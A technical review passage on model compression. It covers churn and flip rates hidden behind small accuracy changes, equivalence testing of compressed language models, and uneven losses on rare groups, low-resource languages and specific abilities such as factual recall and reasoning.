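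KL divergence and churn usually rise together. On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between them. But a published KL figure is hard to interpret, because the same figure can correspond to very different numbers of changed decisions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured this on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. Its "flip rate" is a broader measure than churn because it counts every position where the most probable token changes, whether or not either token is correct.

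In those copies, the share of changed top tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, so a total variation of 0.04 means that roughly 4% of top tokens changed. A small disturbance shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size, but raises KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Halving the number of changed tokens therefore cuts KL divergence to about a quarter, and a developer who reports only KL divergence can make an improvement look larger than it is. In one model family, quantization-aware training reduced KL divergence to 29–57% of its level after post-training quantization, but reduced the flip rate only to 55–77%.

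A second difficulty is that an average doesn't show how divergence is spread across tokens. Suppose one copy has a divergence of 0.01 on each of 100 tokens, and another has a divergence of 1 on a single token and none on the other 99. Both average 0.01, but by the square-root rule the first copy should change about ten times as many top tokens as the second. In practice, a few tokens carry most of the divergence on grade-school maths problems, where most tokens are nearly certain, while on ordinary prose it is spread more evenly.

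Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often KL divergence ranked them wrongly. This happened in 0.2% of pairs when the copies came from the same model and were tested on the same text. Across different models and texts, it happened in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. KL divergence is therefore a sound way to rank methods within one study, but poor for comparing figures from different studies.

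### How much churn the public record contains

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for the same cancellation in already published results. Singh collected item-by-item records for quantized models and their originals, ranging from 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights, and kept only items where both models had received an identical prompt. That left 1,707 comparisons, each of one pair of models on one task. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 points.

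In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got a different set of items right. The median churn among the 145 was 7.2%. The most extreme case was a 7-billion-weight model tested on 198 geography questions, where 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. A developer could truthfully have reported no change in accuracy even though about a third of the items had changed. Exact ties are more likely on short tests, and Singh presents this case to illustrate the mechanism, not as a typical result.

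Volunteers' compressions of 2023 models supplied 1,398 of the comparisons, with a median churn of 13.7%. The other 309 came from one vendor's later releases of Llama 3.1, with a median churn of 4.8%. Churn was about a third as high in the newer releases, but the ratio of churn to net change was 5.2 in both groups.

That ratio depends partly on test length. If gains and losses are equally likely, 12% churn produces a median net change of about 2.3 points on a 100-question test by chance alone, and about 0.23 points on a 10,000-question test. Most of the comparisons cover single MMLU subjects, many of them short, so some of the 2.2 points is probably sampling noise, and longer tests would show a higher ratio. The records also aren't a random sample of compressed models, because they include only models that somebody chose to evaluate and publish, and all the compressed ones are quantized rather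 than pruned.

### Testing for equivalence

Researchers often test whether chance alone could explain the difference between two models' scores. If it could, they report no significant difference. Readers may mistake this for evidence that the models are equivalent, but a short benchmark can miss a large loss. With churn of about 18%, the score difference on a 100-question benchmark has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a model that had truly lost 5 points would show no significant difference about three times in four. A benchmark with fewer questions would miss the loss even more often.

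An equivalence test assumes that the two models differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, such as 2 points in either direction. One test must then rule out that the compressed model is worse by 2 points or more, and another that it is better by 2 points or more. With the usual 5% error rate for each, both tests succeed exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2.

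Both models answer the same items, so each item can score −1 if it turned wrong, +1 if it turned right and 0 if its correctness did not change. The average score is the net change in accuracy. If the true average is zero, the variance of the scores equals the churn, because every changed item contributes a square of 1 and every unchanged item contributes 0. Singh uses this to estimate how many items a test needs for a margin $m$:

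$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\,\sqrt{\text{churn}}}{m}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 sets the 5% error rate. The 0.842 is meant to give an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference.

Singh's worked case is Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-weight model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It compares two 4-bit versions of the model with each other, not a compressed model with its original. One version comes from GPTQ and the other from AWQ, a method that uses calibration text to find the weights on the largest inputs and rescales them to reduce their rounding error. The GPTQ version solved 74.28% of the problems and the AWQ version 73.70%, averaged over five calibration samples. Going from GPTQ to AWQ, 9.12% of items turn wrong and 8.54% turn right, so the net gap is 0.58 points and the churn is 17.66%. For a margin of 2 points,

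$$n=\left(\frac{2.487\times\sqrt{0.1766}}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 2{,}730$$

Singh used 1,000 problems, and the standard GSM8K test set has only 1,319. With 1,000 problems and this much churn, the 90% interval from a single run extends about 2.2 points on either side of the observed gap, so it would not fit inside a 2-point margin even if the two scores were identical. The versions may still differ by less than 2 points, but the test is too short to show it.

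Even 2,730 items are too few for an 80% chance of passing both tests, as equivalence requires. The formula gives each test an 80% chance, but the chance that both pass is only about 60%. Raising it to 80% takes about 3,780 items. Even a small real difference raises the requirement further. If the true gap were 1 point, only 1 point would separate it from the margin, and the requirement would rise to about 10,900 items.

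The requirement depends on churn and not directly on how hard the questions are. These are Singh's figures for three benchmarks at their typical churn:

| Benchmark | Median churn | Items for ±2 points | Items for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 2,993 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 4,735 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 8,656 |

Requiring an 80% chance of passing both tests would raise every item count by about 39%. GPQA is the hardest of the three for most models but needs the fewest items, because compression changes fewer of its outcomes. Treating the two models' results as unrelated samples, although both answered the same questions, would multiply the number of items needed by 2.3 for GSM8K and 9.7 for GPQA.

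Most published comparisons don't establish whether a compressed model performs differently from its original. Among the older comparisons, 4.9% pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, 26.5% show a detectable difference, and about 69% do neither. Among those for the vendor's newer releases, 17.2% pass, 6.1% show a difference, and about 78% do neither.

### What published claims leave out

Singh also audited claims that a compressed model matched its original or lost almost nothing. The audit began with 17 claims from research papers, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation. Singh dropped one because the sentence recorded for it did not appear in its source. The remaining 16 included claims from the GPTQ, SparseGPT and Wanda papers.

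None of the 16 sources declared an equivalence margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number that was a result of the evaluation. None released item-by-item answers for the tasks in its claim, although three did for other tasks. An outsider therefore cannot calculate the churn behind any of these claims or run an equivalence test on them.

Of the 11 sources that could be assessed, ten had tests with enough items for a 2-point margin, even after the 39% increase. The other, the GPTQ paper, had 1,838 items and needed an estimated 2,010. Five more sources gave too little information to assess or used a measure outside Singh's method. No source reported its own churn, so all of these estimates use churn figures from the public record. The figure used for SparseGPT and Wanda comes from quantized models, so it is a doubtful substitute for one from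 pruned models.

The audit shows that some of the best-known claims in this area rest on evidence that readers cannot check, mostly because a stated margin and a file of a few megabytes are missing. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and several are probably right. The 16 sources are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to represent the whole field.

### Choosing between two compressed versions

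A developer who has decided to compress a model often has to choose between two methods at the same number of bits. The two methods' scores tend to be close, so cancellation is more complete. Singh compared 4-bit GPTQ with 4-bit AWQ on four models and two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. For each of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, Singh repeated the compression with five random draws of calibration text from the same collection of web pages, giving both methods the same draw each time. The median ratio of churn to net gap was 12.7.

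Changing only the calibration draw reversed the ranking of the two methods in five of the eight cells. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, GPTQ led by 2.2 points with one draw and AWQ led by 2.3 points with another. Williams and Aletras had already shown that a method's score on a single task can depend on which calibration passages it receives. This variation is enough to change the ranking when two methods are close.

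The MMLU results are the stronger evidence because Singh ran all 14,042 questions and the spread across draws was at least five times the standard error in every cell. Two of the five reversals are on MMLU, including one for Llama 3.1 8B, where the result ranged from a 4.7-point lead for AWQ to a 1.8-point lead for GPTQ. The other three are on GSM8K, where 1,000 problems are too few to distinguish small gaps from noise. Averaging over the five draws gave a more stable ranking in most cells, so a developer who can run several compressions should not choose a method from the results of just one.

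### Scoring errors and harmless changes

All of these measures require fixed scoring, because a change in scoring can alter results more than compression does. Singh scored one set of GSM8K answers from an uncompressed 1.5-billion-weight model with two answer-extraction rules from the same evaluation software, and accuracy was 0.232 under one and 0.566 under the other. The stricter rule rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign. On a 200-problem subset, switching rules changed the correctness of 45.5% of items, while replacing the model with a quantized version changed 28.7% on average. If compression makes a model write dollar signs more often, the stricter rule will count that as lost arithmetic ability. This is one reason to correct for answer format, as well as lucky guesses, before deciding which abilities a model has lost.

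A mismatch of this kind may explain some of the results in Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*. They quantized four models to between 8 and 2 bits and measured "correctness agreement", the share of items that both versions get right. Like churn, it can expose changes that accuracy hides. If two models each score 60%, their agreement can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. With both accuracies known, one measure converts into the other:

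$$\text{churn}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}+\text{accuracy}_{\text{compressed}}-2\times\text{agreement}$$

Rababah and colleagues report that their highest agreement, 0.682, implies a flip rate of 31.8%. Subtracting 0.682 from 1 wrongly counts every question that both versions got wrong as a flip, because 0.682 is the share that both got right. The figure comes from a 6-bit version of Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, where the original scored 0.808 and the compressed model 0.710. The share of questions that only one version got right was therefore 0.808 + 0.710 − 2 × 0.682, or 15.4%.

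Even the corrected figure may overstate the effect of quantization. Mistral's accuracy on those questions fell from 0.808 to 0.710 at 8 bits and was 0.712 in one of the 4-bit versions. Coarser rounding should do more damage, so the 8-bit version should not already show nearly all of the loss. On a two-option test of pronouns, a 6-bit Vicuna-7B had churn of about 45%, close to the 50% expected from two models guessing independently at random. The median for that test in Singh's records is 9.2%. The originals and the quantized models most likely ran under different software or scoring settings. Equal accuracy can still hide changed answers, but these numbers are a poor guide to how many answers quantization changes.

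Some churn is also harmless. If the original gave one option a probability of 0.41 and another 0.40, its choice was nearly arbitrary, and switching between them loses little. In the 16-bit arithmetic that Felicio used, the two most probable tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.2% of steps, and these ties accounted for most of the changes under the smallest disturbances. A change is stronger evidence of damage when the original favored its answer by a wide margin, but plain churn counts all changes equally. When a model samples its answers at random, even the original's answers differ from run to run, and that variation is the baseline for judging the compressed model's churn.

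Dutta and colleagues tested whether churn correlates with worse behaviour by having GPT-4 grade answers to 80 two-part questions. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model scored 7.43 out of 10 at 16 bits and between 6.80 and 7.02 in its three 4-bit versions. For the larger models, higher churn on MMLU correlated with lower grades. Some of the smaller models scored higher after quantization, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. Their hand-picked examples of lapses include a 4-bit model that listed books from 1954 when the user had asked only for books published after 1980. They describe flips as a warning sign that may or may not lead to visible harm.

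The amount of harm depends on the direction of the changes as well as their number. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) counts "drops", where only the original is right, separately from "leapfrogs", where only the quantized model is right. According to Felicio, the paper found that KL divergence tracks the number of disagreements but not their direction. In Felicio's own results, two pruned copies of a 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same share of changed top tokens. The copy made by magnitude pruning lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the one made with Wanda gained 4.8.

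## Why losses fall on rare examples and small groups

Churn measures how many answers compression changes, but not which ones. Experiments since 2019, first on image classifiers and later on language models, have found that the losses from compression tend to concentrate on unusual inputs and on groups with few training examples. A small average loss can therefore conceal larger losses on those inputs and groups.

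### Images that pruned classifiers label differently

Two networks trained from different random starting points disagree on some images even if neither is pruned. To separate the effect of pruning from this variation, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared populations of networks. The researchers trained 30 networks for each level of compression, most importantly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In the pruned networks, they gradually set the smallest weights to zero during training, until 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of all weights were zero. The quantized networks had their numbers rounded after training.

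For each test image, Hooker and colleagues found the most common label among the 30 original networks and the most common label among the 30 pruned ones. If the two labels differ, the image is a pruning-identified exemplar:

$$\text{PIE}_{i,t}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y^{M}_{i,0}\neq y^{M}_{i,t}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $y^{M}_{i,t}$ is the most common label for image $i$ at sparsity $t$. The definition does not use the correct label, so either label may be right, or both may be wrong.

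| Treatment | Accuracy | Exemplars among 50,000 test images | Categories that changed significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |
| 16-bit rounding | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |
| 8-bit rounding (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 2,093 | 119 |

The last column counts categories whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. Some categories gained, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

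The 16-bit row helps show how much of the other counts could be due to chance. Rounding from 32 bits to 16 hardly changes a network, yet it produced more exemplars than pruning 30% of the weights. Around 2,000 of these images are therefore probably borderline cases, on which two sets of 30 networks can disagree by chance. Chance also affects the category counts, since a test with a 5% error rate will flag about 50 of 1,000 categories even if nothing has changed. Allowing for chance, there is little sign of selective loss at 30% sparsity and strong evidence of it at 70% and 90%. Rounding to 8 bits produced no more exemplars than chance would, but it affected about twice as many categories as 16-bit rounding.

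The exemplars were difficult even before pruning. The original networks labelled 76.75% of all test images correctly, but only 39.81% of the exemplars found at 90% sparsity. We would expect this if pruning mostly changes predictions where the top answer scored only slightly higher than the runner-up, as it does in language models.

Pruning also reduced accuracy more on degraded images than on clean ones. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by about 5% of its original value on clean images and by 8% on images with altered brightness. On images with impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values, it fell by 40%, from 42.23% to 25.29%. At 70% sparsity, the fall under impulse noise was 10%.

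### Errors by sex and age

A category of crab matters less than a category of people. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, repeated the experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with networks that predict whether a person has blond hair. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. These are the error rates before and after pruning 95% of the weights:

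| Group | All errors | Non-blond people labelled blond | Blond people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30% → 6.61% | 2.73% → 3.08% | 22.03% → 29.57% |
| Men | 2.37% → 2.95% | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.92% |
| Women | 7.15% → 8.92% | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.09% → 26.78% |
| Younger people | 5.17% → 6.23% | 2.59% → 2.67% | 21.35% → 28.57% |
| Older people | 5.73% → 7.78% | 3.18% → 4.32% | 24.47% → 33.13% |

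Hooker and colleagues emphasise the error rate in the middle column, which rose by half for men and by only 6% for women. They conclude that pruning preserves average performance at the expense of rare features. But which sex is affected more depends on the measure. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both men and women, but the increase in percentage points was three times as large for women. The pruned networks missed an extra 7.7 of every 100 blond women and 5.3 of every 100 blond men, although the original networks had already missed most of the men.

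The result for age is clearer. Results worsened more for older people than for younger people on every measure, both in percentage points and in proportion. Older people make up roughly a quarter of the sample, judging by the averages. The share of older men wrongly labelled blond doubled from 1.12% to 2.25%, while the share of younger men rose only from 0.81% to 0.86%.

Better training can prevent much of this. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, used the same photographs and network design. They trained for longer, had each network predict all 40 labelled attributes together, and removed the smallest weights in the whole network instead of a fixed share from each layer. Average accuracy rose from 90.4% in the unpruned network to 91.3% at 95% sparsity.

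Iofinova and colleagues mainly measured bias by how far a network exaggerates a link between a group and an attribute. For example, if men are 80% of the people wearing neckties but 85% of those the network labels as wearing one, the measure is 0.05. At 90–95% sparsity, they found no significant increase in this or any of their other bias measures, but above 95%, bias rose for some groups. The training recipe affected bias even without pruning. The measure for the link between being male and having a "big nose" was 0.11 when a network learned that attribute alone and 0.03 when it learned all 40 attributes.

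### How group size and difficulty raise the cost

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explained the disparity by applying the Taylor formula behind Optimal Brain Damage to each group separately. That method ignores the gradient because it averages nearly zero after training, but the average can conceal a downward slope for one group and an upward slope for another. If $R(a)$ is the increase in group $a$'s average loss and $\delta$ is the change in the weights, then

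$$R(a)\le\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert+\tfrac12\,\lambda_a\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\text{higher-order terms}$$

The gradient norm $\lVert g_a\rVert$ measures how steeply the group's loss slopes at the trained weights. The largest eigenvalue of the group's Hessian, $\lambda_a$, is the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most sharply. The size of the weight change, $\lVert\delta\rVert$, is the same for every group because all groups share one network.

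Small groups tend to have steep gradients. Suppose two groups of $n_a$ and $n_b$ examples make up the training set. At a minimum of the loss,

$$n_a\,g_a+n_b\,g_b=0$$

so a group with one ninth as many examples has a gradient nine times as large. Training stops at weights that are nearly ideal for the large group, even if the small group's loss still slopes steeply there.

Difficult examples add to both the gradient and curvature terms. Tran and colleagues showed that a group's gradient is bounded by its prediction errors multiplied by the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights, so a group with large errors can have a steep gradient. For a network with two possible answers, the bound on the curvature includes $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives one of them. This product is 0.25 at the decision boundary, where $p$ is 0.5, and only 0.0475 when $p$ is 0.95. Examples near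 the boundary therefore tend to have higher curvature, and the network's preferred answer has only a narrow lead that is easily reversed.

Take a made-up training set with 900 examples in group A and 100 in group B. The network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.95 in group A and 0.6 in group B, so $p(1-p)$ is roughly five times as large for B. Assume that the curvatures differ by the same factor:

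| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 900 | 100 |
| Gradient norm | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Largest curvature | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Limit on extra loss, weight change of size 1 | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 | 0.18 + 0.25 = 0.43 |
| Limit on extra loss, weight change of size 2 | 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 | 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 |

If we ignore the higher-order terms, B could lose about six times as much as A. Heavier pruning widens the difference between the two limits from 0.36 to 1.12.

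These figures are upper bounds because the formula uses the size of the weight change and ignores its direction. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so a change that raises B's loss by 0.18 through the gradient term lowers A's by 0.02, and the reverse change lowers B's loss and raises A's. In both cases the average loss over all 1,000 examples stays the same, since 900 × 0.02 equals 100 × 0.18. One group's loss can therefore rise while the average stays the same, but the theorem does not imply that it must be the small group's. The rule about group size also strictly holds only for two groups, and the analysis assumes a small change to the weights, whereas removing 90% of them is a large one.

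The experiments mostly followed the expected pattern. Tran and colleagues pruned a network that classifies faces by ethnicity in UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 photographs. The largest group, labelled "White", made up 42% of the images, and its accuracy held steady or rose. The group labelled "Others", which made up 7%, started with much lower accuracy and a steeper gradient, and pruning sharply reduced its accuracy.

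Their correction requires each group's average loss to match the overall loss during training. This is a substitute for equalising the gradients and curvatures directly, which took over ten times as long. They tested it on a small network that classified ethnicity, and measured the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served age groups. At 90% sparsity, applying the correction after pruning cut the gap from 13.4 points to 5.0. Overall accuracy also fell, from 55.9% to 47.2%, so much of the improvement may have come from doing worse on the better-served groups. At 70% sparsity, the gap grew slightly, from 15.2 points to 16.3. The best trade-off was at 50% sparsity, where correcting both before and after pruning reduced the gap from 18.6 points to 14.4 and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

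The uncorrected results in this test don't fit the theory well, because the gap between age groups was smaller with heavier pruning. It was 17.9 points at 30% sparsity and 13.4 at 90%.

### Languages with little training text

Language models provide a separate test, because they learn from far more text in some languages than in others. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, quantized four multilingual models of 8 to 103 billion weights. At 8 bits the losses were usually negligible. A simple 4-bit scheme lowered the largest model's scores by an average of 0.7% in languages that use the Latin script and 1.9% in other languages. Losses were larger in maths, where a 35-billion-weight model at 4 bits lost 2.2% of its score in English but an average of 13.1% in five other languages, including 17.3% in Chinese.

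The developers had not published the training mix, so Marchisio and colleagues used the amount of text in each language in a large web collection as a stand-in. Across nine languages, this amount accounted for 24% of the variation in losses at 8 bits and 63% at 4 bits.

They also asked fluent speakers to compare answers to 150 difficult prompts. For Japanese, they report a 16.0% drop by these ratings, against 1.7% on automatic tests. The two percentages are not in the same units, because the first means that the 4-bit model won 42% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. With so few prompts, 42% is about two standard errors below a tie. The ratings suggest that automatic tests miss some damage. They don't suggest that the damage depends on a language's writing system, since French did as badly as Japanese, while Korean and Spanish lost little.

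Several later studies found larger differences:

- *Translation at 4 bits.* *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B on COMET, an automatic score of translation quality. Translation into English lost 0.3 points from French and 1.5 from Japanese, but 7.7 from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam.
- *Perplexity at 3 bits.* In *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026), perplexity for a 3-billion-weight model rose to 1.35 times its original level in English and 4.37 times in Arabic. A trained correction recovered 70–83% of the loss in languages with non-Latin scripts.
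- *Pruning at 40% sparsity.* According to *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025), the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight model fell by 3.1% in English, 4.8% in Arabic and 7.9% in Kannada.

Not every study found larger losses in languages with less training text. Von Rad and colleagues found that an 8-billion-weight Llama model quantized with GPTQ kept 99.9% of its score on knowledge tests but 90.1% on multilingual ones. Within the multilingual tests, however, languages with little training text did not consistently lose more than the others. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no extra loss outside English for a 70-billion-weight Llama model, and no significant benefit from calibrating in another language. Marchisio and colleagues had also found that larger models lost less at 4 bits.

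The accuracy a model loses in a rare language can depend heavily on the calibration text used for pruning. Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a recent archive of web pages, compared with 42.6% for English. In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) pruned four models whose layers contain many small networks, called experts. Each token uses only a few of them. When they used English calibration text to choose a quarter of the experts to remove, accuracy on reading questions fell by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. One model dropped from 94.3% to 93.3% in English, and from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, which is below the 25% expected from guessing.

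Calibrating on Lithuanian text removed most of this difference. On average, Lithuanian lost 23.5 points more than English with English calibration, but only 3.0 points more with Lithuanian calibration. Switching to Lithuanian text never significantly harmed English comprehension. Both calibrations left the same number of experts, so most of the loss depended on which experts were removed. But even with Lithuanian calibration, removing half the experts lowered three of the models' Lithuanian scores by 6–15 points, and the fourth model collapsed.

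Unlike Wanda's, this scoring method averages an expert's contribution only over the tokens that reach it. This should help protect rare uses, because an expert can score highly even if it receives few tokens. With English calibration text, however, an expert that matters for Lithuanian may receive only a few tokens and contribute little to them, or receive no tokens and score zero. The sets of experts kept under English and Lithuanian calibration overlapped by 90–94%. The experts removed under English calibration had received 20.2% of the original model's expert selections for Lithuanian text, compared with 13.6% for English.

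### Whether the affected examples are worth keeping

It is tempting to conclude that a compressed network has lost valuable knowledge of rare cases. But an example can also be unusual because its label is wrong, in which case the network may be better off without it. Hooker and colleagues investigated this in their 2019 study by asking 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet photographs without knowing which were exemplars:

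| Description | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or too little information to tell | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Requires a fine distinction between similar categories | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Blurred or otherwise corrupted | 13.72% | 14.37% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.76% | 3.43% |

About a fifth of the exemplars had a bad label. More than half showed several objects, such as a canoe and a paddle, so the compressed model's label could be as reasonable as the original model's. Exemplars that require fine distinctions, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, are more likely to reflect lost knowledge, because making those distinctions is a real ability.

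Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, directly tested the effect of bad labels. They first ranked training images by how far the network's predictions were from the labels early in training, a sign of how strongly an image influences what the network learns. Gradual pruning with retraining had the largest effect on the most influential images. At the sparsity that gave the best accuracy, the pruned networks generally fitted these images better than the originals did. In some networks pruned further, the fit got worse while test accuracy still exceeded the original's.

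Jin and colleagues suspected that mislabelled images explained this, so they replaced 15%, 30% or 60% of the training labels with random wrong ones. In one set of tests, the original network fitted the false labels almost as well as the true ones, and its loss on the two differed by only 0.03–0.13. In the pruned network the difference was 1.38–2.97, because it no longer fitted many of the false labels. Its test performance improved by 5.2% at the lowest noise level, 16.1% at the middle one and 34.6% at the highest. Across 13 combinations of network, dataset and noise level, the best pruned network beat the original in 11 and matched it in two. But random labels are an extreme case, and most influential examples in ordinary data are useful.

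Even a correctly labelled rare example may teach a network little that it can use elsewhere. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021), in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, trained networks to translate English into German, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Up to 80% sparsity, the pruned networks kept at least 95% of the original's score. At 90% and above, they lost more on randomly chosen sentences than on a test set of common ones. For German, Ahia and colleagues also compared sentences from the training data with new ones:

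| Typical frequency of the words | Training sentences: original | Training sentences: 90% pruned | New sentences: original | New sentences: 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.04 | 24.93 | 22.35 | 23.08 |
| Middle | 80.09 | 26.82 | 23.99 | 23.58 |
| High | 78.91 | 28.58 | 25.47 | 24.86 |

The original network scored 37 points higher than the pruned one on training sentences with rare words, but slightly lower on new sentences of the same kind. It had memorised the training sentences without getting better at translating others like them. Ahia and colleagues conclude that pruning curbs the memorisation of rare material, but the gap was even larger on common training sentences, at 50 points, so pruning seems to have reduced memorisation in general.

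These findings make a changed answer weaker evidence of lost knowledge. A count of exemplars includes cases that reflect bad labels or arbitrary choices as well as those that reflect real abilities, and a worse fit to the training data can be harmless or even helpful. A drop in performance on new questions with reliable answers is much stronger evidence. For example, one model's reading accuracy in Lithuanian fell to the level of guessing, which bad labels cannot explain.

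## Which abilities and facts language models lose first

Compression can hurt a language model far more in one language than in another, and it also affects abilities unevenly. Researchers disagree about which abilities models lose first. Some find that compressed models lose facts but can still work with text in the prompt, while others find that models keep the facts but get worse at reasoning. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers score their tests.

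### Facts first or reasoning first

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned six models of up to 33 billion weights, mainly with SparseGPT, and tested how much different kinds of task depend on stored knowledge. In closed-book questions, the prompt contains only the question, so the answer has to come from the weights. Open-book questions add a passage that contains the answer. In overriding questions, the passage gives a false answer, and the model has to follow the passage. Jin and colleagues also tested in-context learning, which means learning a pattern from examples in the prompt. The model sees 32 short lists of numbers, each labelled according to a hidden rule, and has to label a new list.

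| Task | Highest sparsity with a loss of 5% or less |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | 30–40% |
| Open-book questions | 50–60% |
| Overriding questions | 70% |
| In-context learning | 60–70% |

Pruning with Wanda and replacing a large model with a smaller, unpruned one both gave the same ranking, though the gaps were smaller with Wanda. Going from 30 to 13 billion weights lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, while a model with 6.7 billion weights still came within 5% on open-book questions. Jin and colleagues suggest that every independent fact needs its own share of the weights, whereas one small mechanism may serve many kinds of in-context learning. They did not test this explanation.

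In *The Cost of Compression*, Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) also found that compression easily removes stored facts. They had BERT and similar older models fill in the missing word in factual sentences, such as a composer's place of birth. Accuracy fell rapidly beyond 50% sparsity. Rounding all the main layers of the smaller BERT model to 8 bits cut its accuracy on one set of facts from 30.3% to 11.5%, while rounding only the attention layers hardly changed it. But they did not compare recall with other abilities in the same models, so their results don't show whether facts are lost first.

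Von Rad and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the comparison of seven compression techniques mentioned earlier. After Wanda removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the model kept 83.7% of its score on knowledge tests, 73.0% on instruction following, 68.2% on multilingual and cultural tests, and 40.2% on reasoning. The gap between knowledge and reasoning was smaller in Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept 90.4% on knowledge and 79.2% on reasoning. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that developers have in effect tuned compression methods to knowledge tests, because those are the tests they usually report.

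Part of the gap came from the calibration text. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web pages with maths problems and science questions, a pruned Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, rose from 36.9% to 55%. Some of the new text came from the same collection of problems as the test, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of maths. Quantized models did not benefit significantly from the change.

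### Correcting for lucky guesses

The knowledge tests in that comparison are multiple-choice. A model that has forgotten everything will still score about 25% on a four-option test, but close to zero on maths problems where it has to write the answer. Comparing the share of the original score that survives therefore makes multiple-choice abilities look sturdier than they are. The remedy is to measure only the part of the score above chance:

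$$c=\frac{a-\kappa}{a_0-\kappa}$$

Here $a_0$ is the original model's accuracy, $a$ is the compressed model's accuracy and $\kappa$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. A value of 1 means no loss, and 0 means that the model does no better than a guess. Applied to the Llama 3.1 8B scores that von Rad and colleagues published, the correction gives:

| Version | MMLU score | Share of MMLU score kept | Share of MMLU kept above chance | Share of GSM8K kept |
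|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | – | – | – |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 48.3% | 79% | 64% | 48% |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 40.6% | 66% | 43% | 25% |
| Wanda, two weights in every four | 27.6% | 45% | 7% | 6% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 61.4% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Minitron-Depth (layers removed, then distilled) | 60.9% | 99% | 99% | 39% |

Once its scores are corrected for guessing, the model had lost nearly all of its knowledge and maths under the most damaging pruning, although its raw scores suggest it kept almost half its knowledge and hardly any of its maths. At 50% sparsity, the correction narrows the gap between the two losses but doesn't close it. It makes no difference for the last two versions, because their MMLU scores barely changed. Minitron-Depth kept its MMLU score but lost most of its maths, which guessing cannot explain. The answer format still might, since MMLU questions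 are multiple choice with four options and GSM8K problems require a worked solution.

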